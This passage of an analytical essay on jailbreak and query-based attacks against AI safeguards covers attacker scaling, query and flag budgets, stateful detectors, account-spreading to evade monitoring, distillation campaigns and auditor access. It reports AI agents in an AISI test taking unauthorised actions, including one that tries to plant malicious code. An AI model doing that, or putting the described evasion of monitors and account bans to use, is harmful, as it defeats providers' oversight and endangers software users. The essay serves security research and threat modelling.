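logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Two models with equal scores give a success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 60% succeeds on about 8% of requests to a target that scores 80%, and with the scores reversed the rate is 71%.

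The quality of the judge made almost no difference over 25 tries. A better judge helped only when the attacker could send just one input, because it was better at picking the most promising one. This is further evidence that the proposer's knowledge matters more than the scores it receives, though the researchers tested only two proposers. Success also correlated more strongly with the attacker's results in the social sciences than with its results in science and engineering. Knowledge of people may therefore be what helps the attacker, but models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them.

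General capability is still an imperfect predictor of attack success. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers, probably because of their safety training. In the original PAIR experiments, GPT-3.5 was a worse proposer than the much smaller Vicuna, succeeding on 69% of requests while Vicuna succeeded on 78%. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was held back by its safety training and by trouble following the required format. With a 7-billion-parameter proposer, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep curve, even allowing for different requests and judges.

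Training a small attacker model to jailbreak can also make up for its size. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that, after reinforcement learning, jailbreak much larger models. This training requires many answers from some model, so it may move queries to the training stage rather than eliminate them.

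*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine target models in ten-turn conversations. The attackers received instructions but no further help. The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score at least once across all attackers, targets and turns. Each request had up to 360 chances, because there were 36 attacker-target pairs and ten turns per conversation.

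DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.9%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan in its messages or started trying to prevent the jailbreak, so being a large reasoning model was evidently not enough to make an attacker effective. The target mattered just as much. All four attackers together succeeded on 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and 2.9% to Claude 4 Sonnet. Plain requests succeeded at most 4.3% of the time on any target, but each had one try, while the attackers had 40 turns of conversation.

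These studies suggest that a capable, cooperative proposer can replace some queries. They don't show how many, because Panfilov and colleagues fixed the number of tries and measured success. Finding out would require fixing the success rate and counting the queries each attacker needs to reach it.

### Where the proposer belongs in the tuple

In Biggio and Roli's notation, Best-of-N and PAIR both get (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), because neither attacker knows any part of the target exactly. The notation has no good place for PAIR's proposer, the model that suggests prompts. The proposer resembles a surrogate, and if its training text and alignment training were similar to the target's, it may contain a fair estimate of how the target responds. But the attacker uses it to suggest prompts rather than searching for inputs that fool it, and may not understand why the suggestions work.

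The proposer fits better into the formula for the best attack, where the attacker chooses x′ from the set Φ(x) to maximise A(x′, θ). For a language model, Φ(x) contains nearly any text, which is too much to search, and the proposer determines which part of it the attacker tries first. Two attackers with the same tuple, the same feedback and the same number of queries can therefore get very different results if one has a better proposer.

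In the extreme case, Kulshreshtha and colleagues use the target as its own proposer. Their attacker has no other model for writing attacks, yet the method succeeded on an average of 94.7% of requests across 11 targets, including 98.6% on GPT-5.1 and 61.4% on Claude Opus 4.5. The target's exact weights produce the proposals, but the attacker does not know those weights, so a tuple that lists only the attacker's knowledge would still describe this as zero knowledge.

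## Limits, prices and monitoring of queries

A query count gives every query equal weight. The comparison of 11 jailbreak methods on equal budgets did this by design, counting a refusal the same as any other answer. That suits an attacker who pays only the provider's fee, which is often a fraction of a cent per query. But a provider that notices a harmful request may close the account that sent it, and a new account can cost far more than the query did. An attack that sets off the provider's safeguards 900 times in 1,000 queries can therefore cost much more than one that sets them off 10 times in the same number of queries.

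### A separate price for flagged queries

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting flagged queries separately. A query is flagged if the target classifies it as bad, even if it is harmless. The attacker's cost is

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic price of a query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flag.

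They counted again the queries that known attacks make to an image classifier that returns only labels. The classifier has no forbidden category, so they treated a query as flagged when the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted to escape.

| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| RayS | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
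| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

(RayS measures the change to the image differently, so its totals aren't comparable with the others.)

An attack that uses binary search to find the classifier's boundary can hardly avoid shares this high, because about half its queries are flagged. An attacker can instead start from an image that passes and move towards the boundary in small steps until the first flag. With 10,000 possible positions, binary search takes about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged, while small steps take up to 10,000 queries but lead to only one flag. Taking large steps until the first flag, then small steps from the last image that passed, needs at most about 200 queries and leads to at most two flags. The paper's title refers to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, which has the same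 solution.

Attacks redesigned this way set off 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, but some needed many more queries. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the original RayS attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Meta's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandoned each account at that point would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the redesigned one.

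The redesigned HopSkipJump is harder to justify. It set off about a third fewer flags but sent roughly 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, so it saves money only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. That range includes 3,300, so it is unclear whether the redesign saves money.

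In many of their comparisons, they set c₀, the cost of an unflagged query, to zero. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that attacks designed this way can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the unflagged queries have a cost too. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender. Setting c₀ above zero can address the first objection. The formula handles the second less well because it assigns the same cost to every flag, while a provider may ignore the first few and then close the account.

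Flags also change how useful the different kinds of feedback are. A search guided by a classifier's score usually starts from the forbidden input, so nearly all its queries are flagged until it succeeds. The score reduces the number of queries but may raise the share that are flagged. A search on a surrogate raises no flags, but training the surrogate on the target's answers does raise them, because the attacker has to send the target some bad inputs to get their labels.

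Most automated jailbreakers resemble the search guided by a score, since nearly every attempt contains some version of the harmful request. Best-of-N, which makes thousands of tries per request, would probably look much worse if each flagged try counted against it.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A provider can also look for attacks among queries that seem harmless one at a time. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on the observation that query attacks send long series of nearly identical images. It works in four steps:

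1. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike.
2. The detector stores the lists for each account's recent queries.
3. It calculates the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar earlier ones.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the provider treats the account as an attacker's and closes it.

The researchers tested the detector on small photographs with ten possible labels. The Boundary Attack set it off 288 times in an average of 14,720 queries, and another attack, NES, set it off 6,377 times in 325,200. Both rates are one detection every 51 queries. The detector can't be set off more often than that, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its memory after each detection.

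They then tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query so that it looked unlike the others but still got a useful answer. The attack with the best disguise, which a second neural network produced, succeeded on 76% of images and set off the detector 97 times on average. The same attack set off a simpler detector, which compared pixels directly, only 12 times.

An attacker who knows the rule could also spread the attack over many accounts and stop using each one after 50 queries. The Boundary Attack would then need about 295 accounts to avoid detection, compared with the 288 it would lose by getting caught. Either way, the attacker needs about one account for every 50 undisguised queries. But an attacker who never gets caught can use the same accounts again once the provider deletes the old queries.

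The detector relies on keeping its similarity network secret. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker learns at most about 5.6 bits about the network from each closed account. They suggest delaying closures so that the attacker can't tell which query was responsible. One version of this lowers the leak to 4.4 bits but might halve the number of accounts an attacker needs.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) extends the detector to attacks that make a classifier perform a task it wasn't built for, and later detectors such as Blacklight compare queries with less computation. But in 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that attackers can use a detector's responses to learn which queries it will miss, and they evaded several of these newer systems. The 97 detections are therefore best read as the result of one early attack, and a better attack may need fewer accounts.

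Stricter thresholds would help but would also catch more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. The original detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary images, so a customer who sends 1,000 photographs would set it off once on average. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

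### 660,000 queries against a deployed safeguard

Language models have since provided a much larger example. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, describes an automated attack that learned only whether each input was flagged. Against a safeguard classifier deployed by Anthropic, the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The accounts used were exempt from bans, and AISI says that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on standard accounts. It advises providers to monitor batches of requests for suspicious patterns, because a defence that checks one interaction at a time will struggle to stop such an attack.

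At a twentieth of a cent per query, money was hardly an obstacle. The exemption matters much more, and a calculation with assumed numbers gives an idea of how much. Assume that the provider flags half of the 660,000 queries and closes an account after 100 flags. The attack then needs

660,000 × 0.5 / 100 = 3,300 accounts

Each account lasts for about 200 queries. If we also assume that an account costs a dollar, the accounts cost ten times as much as the queries.

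The result depends on the assumptions. The attacker would need 33,000 accounts if the provider closed each one after 10 flags, but only 330 under the original rule if the attacker cut the flagged share to 5%. The calculation also assumes that the provider judges every account separately. If the provider noticed that hundreds of new accounts were sending variations of the same text, it could close them all long before each had reached 100 flags.

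### How many accounts real actors have obtained

Some organisations have reportedly had many more than the few thousand accounts that the assumed attack needs. The best evidence comes from disputes over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, six times as many as the assumed attack needs, and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

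In a letter to US senators that June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the letter describes nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the campaign to April 22 to June 5. That is an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day, nearly as many as the attack on the safeguard took in total. A later Anthropic report, as summarised by ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges.

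Not every campaign is this large. Google cited one that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare notes.

US officials describe the same pattern with less precise numbers. A White House memo in April, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and reports millions of requests since late 2024, some sent through a grey market in resold access.

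According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July, and the practice is legal and common elsewhere. Anthropic and the three agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself, but they object to the fraudulent accounts, the breach of terms and the scale. Whether the practice is acceptable has no bearing on how many queries were sent. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

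Distillation consists mostly of requests for code, data analysis and the like, which safeguard classifiers aren't meant to flag. The campaigns therefore show that a determined company can obtain tens of thousands of accounts and send tens of millions of unflagged queries, but they are weak evidence of how many flagged queries anyone could send before losing those accounts. A lone attacker may also have less money than a company, although the resellers presumably serve smaller customers too.

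The campaigns are also evidence that comparing accounts can detect abuse where judging single requests fails. Anthropic connected accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other data about the requests, and it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in that campaign, so detection early enough to identify a distiller could come far too late to stop an attack that needs 660,000 queries.

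The three agencies also recommend comparing activity across providers, since the campaigns spread their requests over several. They suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers rather than just blocking them. The same tactic would give someone searching for a jailbreak unreliable feedback without revealing that the provider had noticed. However, a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and not know why.

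### What a query budget should state

A threat model that gives the attacker "660,000 queries" leaves out most of what decides whether anyone could send them. A usable budget should state:

- the number of queries, including failed attempts and any spent on training a surrogate
- how many of them the provider flags, and what counts as a flag
- how many accounts the attacker has, when the provider closes one, and whether it compares accounts with each other
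- how much time the attacker has
- how much money the attacker can spend, on accounts as well as on queries

These amounts depend on one another, as Chen and colleagues showed for their own best attack. An attacker who doesn't mind getting caught needs 97 accounts and about $20 in fees. An attacker with a single account who somehow knows which queries would set off the detector can wait for the stored queries to expire. If the provider keeps them for 100 hours, the attack takes more than a year. If the provider instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with random images, and the attack costs about $1,500.

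With the numbers assumed for the attack on the safeguard, the budget would be 660,000 queries, 330,000 flags, 3,300 accounts and $3,630, plus a time limit. An attacker with the same money but only one account would have to stop after about 200 queries.

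## Whether to assume that the attacker knows everything

An attacker who already has a copy of the target needs hardly any queries, so a cautious designer might ignore query budgets and assume that the attacker knows everything. Cryptographers have worked with a similar assumption since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captured it. The modern version, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

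### What the key would be

Kerckhoffs wanted a key that people could remember without notes and change whenever they liked. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and an attacker who can encrypt any messages they choose learns practically nothing about the key. If the key leaks, its users pick a new one and their later messages are safe again.

A language model and its safeguards contain several secrets, but none of them works like this:

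- The weights of a closed model are secret, but attackers find jailbreaks without them. Replacing them takes a new training run, and the strongest jailbreaks may still work on the new model, as they mostly did in Chang and colleagues' experiment.
- The system prompt is easy to change, but attackers can often extract it.
- A safeguard classifier's threshold is also easy to change, but an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible doesn't need to know it.
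- If the provider picks one of two classifiers at random for each message, even an insider can't predict which. But an attacker whose input gets past only one of them can simply send it again.

The similarity network in Chen and colleagues' detector may be the closest thing to a key, since a provider could replace it without changing the model it protects. But attackers can learn a little about the network from every account the provider closes.

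It is therefore unclear what Kerckhoffs's principle requires of a language model. If the weights are the key, a white-box test gives the attacker more than the principle assumes, because it reveals the key. Otherwise there is no key, and the system has to withstand every possible input without relying on a secret, which nobody has shown a large language model can do.

### Why designers assume the worst

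For an open-weight model, it is realistic to assume perfect knowledge, since anyone can download nearly everything except the training data. Closed weights can leak too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example of a leaked model. It also points out that AI developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors, and a contract can't make those researchers forget what they know. Smaller secrets leak through the API, as the widths of OpenAI's models did.

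Defences have also failed when researchers attacked them more carefully. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences against altered inputs, all accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference, and describes successful attacks on seven. Some defences looked strong because they made the gradients useless for a standard search, until the researchers developed three techniques to get around this.

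But the standard searches already used the classifier's gradients. They lacked a method fitted to the defence, as did earlier attacks on many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. This record is better evidence for assuming that attackers know how a defence works than for assuming that they have the weights.

Theft is also a slightly odd reason to run white-box tests on a closed chatbot's refusals, because a thief can retrain the stolen copy to stop refusing and has no need to jailbreak the provider's. It is a better reason to run them on a classifier, since stolen classifier weights are mainly useful for getting past a classifier that someone else is running.

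### What real attackers do

The case against assuming perfect knowledge starts from how people attack systems in practice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

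This evidence would miss an attacker who uses gradients well. Such an attacker will aim for the lowest possible score, as Biggio and colleagues recommended, so the detector would pass the page with confidence and the page would never appear among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their paper's title suggests. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

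Their other cases suggest that even knowing the weights of one model may not help an attacker much. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The early layers blocked large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reached the layer where deep learning was mainly used. The system also responded after a delay, so spammers had little feedback to learn from.

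In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. An attack evidently takes people's time as well as queries, but researchers have mostly ignored this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

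*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders don't have access to such a system's gradients and usually can't query it, so the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker without gradients can run much the same search as GCG by trying random changes and keeping the best. Andriushchenko and colleagues did something similar to language models, using token probabilities to guide the search. So "Real attackers don't compute gradients" may well be true, but it offers little reassurance to a provider whose model anyone can query. The data behind that claim also predate automated jailbreakers, which have made expertise easier to obtain.

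### When a worst-case test misleads

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. Let q be the share of attempts by informed attackers, and let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of informed and uninformed attackers. The overall rate is

q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀

Suppose every attempt would succeed without the defence. With it, informed attackers succeed 95% of the time and uninformed ones 5%. If 1% of attempts come from informed attackers, the overall success rate is 5.9%. A white-box test would show a 95% success rate, and a designer who relied on that figure alone might reject a defence that stops 94% of attacks.

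The weak point in this argument is that q can change overnight. One informed attacker can publish a jailbreak, and people who know nothing about the model can then copy it. If half of all attempts used the published method, the overall rate would rise to 50%. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks takes this into account. Its four axes, listed in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily a malicious actor can get hold of it. The last, which Anthropic calls discoverability, covers both finding a jailbreak and copying one.

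Secrecy can also delay attackers, though perhaps not for long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Keeping a model's weights closed can therefore delay public access to its skills by some months, giving defenders time to fix vulnerable software. These figures don't measure how long a secret about a safeguard lasts.

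### What to assume and what to disclose

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing which attackers a developer should assume in tests with how much the developer should tell the public about the finished system. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns only the first question. For example, an army can test its cipher against people who have the manual and still keep the manual secret.

A developer already has its model's weights, so it risks little by giving them to its own testers, and it can keep a bad result internal while engineers work on the problem. Publishing the weights, however, is irreversible.

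**Publishing a safeguard classifier.** If a company publishes the classifier that guards its chatbot, outsiders can look for its mistakes and other companies can use it. But attackers can also search for weaknesses on their own computers. The attack that AISI described needed about 660,000 queries to a deployed classifier, any of which the provider could have noticed. With the weights, an attacker might send only the finished input to the provider. Even if few attackers would bother, one who shares the result is enough. The company should therefore test the classifier as if attackers had it, but it has good reason not to publish the version it uses. An older version trained from the same base might be nearly as useful to an attacker, since jailbreaks carried over well between Chang and colleagues' models from the same pretraining run.

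Attackers who saw a model's full written reasoning needed far fewer queries in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, so hiding it makes attacks harder without preventing them. Hiding it also makes the model harder to check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that raw reasoning can help evaluators tell a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. A developer can show the reasoning to evaluators and hide it from users. Tests should still include an attacker who sees the reasoning, because users have found ways to extract it before.

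Withholding a description of the MELON defence made Nasr and colleagues' search attack less successful, but the attack still worked most of the time. A design is also hard to change once it leaks, while a provider can change a threshold quickly. Publishing the design and keeping the adjustable settings secret would be closest to what Kerckhoffs intended.

When a developer withholds details, outsiders can still check whether it has good reasons. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, but made that text available to technical employees and promised it to some external reviewers. It asks the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

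### What secrecy adds when queries are free

If an attacker can query freely, a secret is worth at most what it costs to do without it:

value of the secret ≤ extra queries needed × cost per query

Nearly all the cost of AISI's attack came from the account closures assumed earlier. If the provider closes no accounts, secrecy only delays the attack, by roughly a day at the average rate reported for Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign.

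Monitoring depends on secrecy, because an attacker who has all the weights can test attacks on their own copy and send the provider few queries to catch. Secrecy helps most when the target gives outsiders few answers, as with Facebook's spam detection or a network's intrusion detector. It helps a public chatbot less, because the chatbot has to answer people to be useful.

### Why auditors want more than an attacker gets

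External auditors often have little more access than an ordinary user, which Casper and colleagues argue isn't enough. They distinguish black-, grey- and white-box access to the system from "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Their main objection to black-box audits is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

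One of their examples is a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare answers in sample conversations. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a small classifier on them to tell whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it, though a better classifier might find what the first one missed.

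Casper and colleagues also argued that white-box attacks are more effective and efficient than black-box ones. This is largely true for images, but Nasr and colleagues later found gradient attacks on language models unreliable, which weakens this part of the case. Casper and colleagues' argument about fine-tuning doesn't depend on such attacks. Retraining a model on a few harmful examples can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed, and an auditor who can only send prompts may never see them.

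*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary and still not be enough for a rigorous audit.

The usual objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that runs the auditors' programs on the model without letting them copy it. Making such an API both flexible and secure was still an open research problem in 2024. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

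### Access for outside testers in 2026

Charnock and colleagues have since used the argument to define three levels of access. They believe these levels correspond to the standards for "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt, list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
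| AL2 | Grey-box, such as token probabilities and fine-tuning | Classifier thresholds and error rates | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including gradients and the classifiers themselves | Safety training data, full internal test reports | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

"Black-box" access is much broader here than it is for an attacker. It can include a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, the model's raw reasoning, and the ability to turn off the safeguard classifiers.

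The code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as "highly limited" and at the developer's discretion.

The best-documented recent case is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received several versions of the same OpenAI model. One had its biological classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set. SecureBio got access on October 26, received updated versions on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. This gave it 15 weekdays, only five of them after the update.

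Having separate versions helped testers find a weakness. An early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so a tester with only the finished product would have had no sign that one of its layers was failing.

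Other testers got less access, or none. The UK's AISI and Apollo Research evaluated GPT-6 Astra for alignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But in September, AISI reportedly got no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, although similar US organisations did (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

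Deep access also carries risks. In an AISI test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards.

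### The attackers in developers' safety reports

The same OpenAI system card describes jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use. This covers a worst case in which the attacker has got past those safeguards, whether by stealing the classifiers, querying them 660,000 times or luck. The attackers in the tests have much less than perfect knowledge. One set of prompts came from attacker models that had practised on earlier GPT models, so it tests whether attacks transfer to the target from closely related models. Other attackers hold a conversation with the target and adapt to its answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful against n attempts by these attackers only if it resists all n.

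Anthropic tests the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker, a language model without refusal training. The attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. In describing the test, Anthropic does not mention giving the attacker access to the weights of the model or its classifiers.

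Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no jailbreak that worked across tasks and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got an exploit by combining Fable's answers to seemingly harmless requests with the work of a weaker model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon.

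These attackers are realistic, and the results are good evidence about people with similar access and patience. But the larger of the two outside tests used about 1% as many queries as AISI's attack on an earlier Anthropic safeguard, and the automated attacker's limit was even lower, so none of these tests could have completed a search as long as AISI's. Anthropic could cover much of that gap by giving a test attacker the classifiers' weights instead of sending hundreds of thousands more queries.
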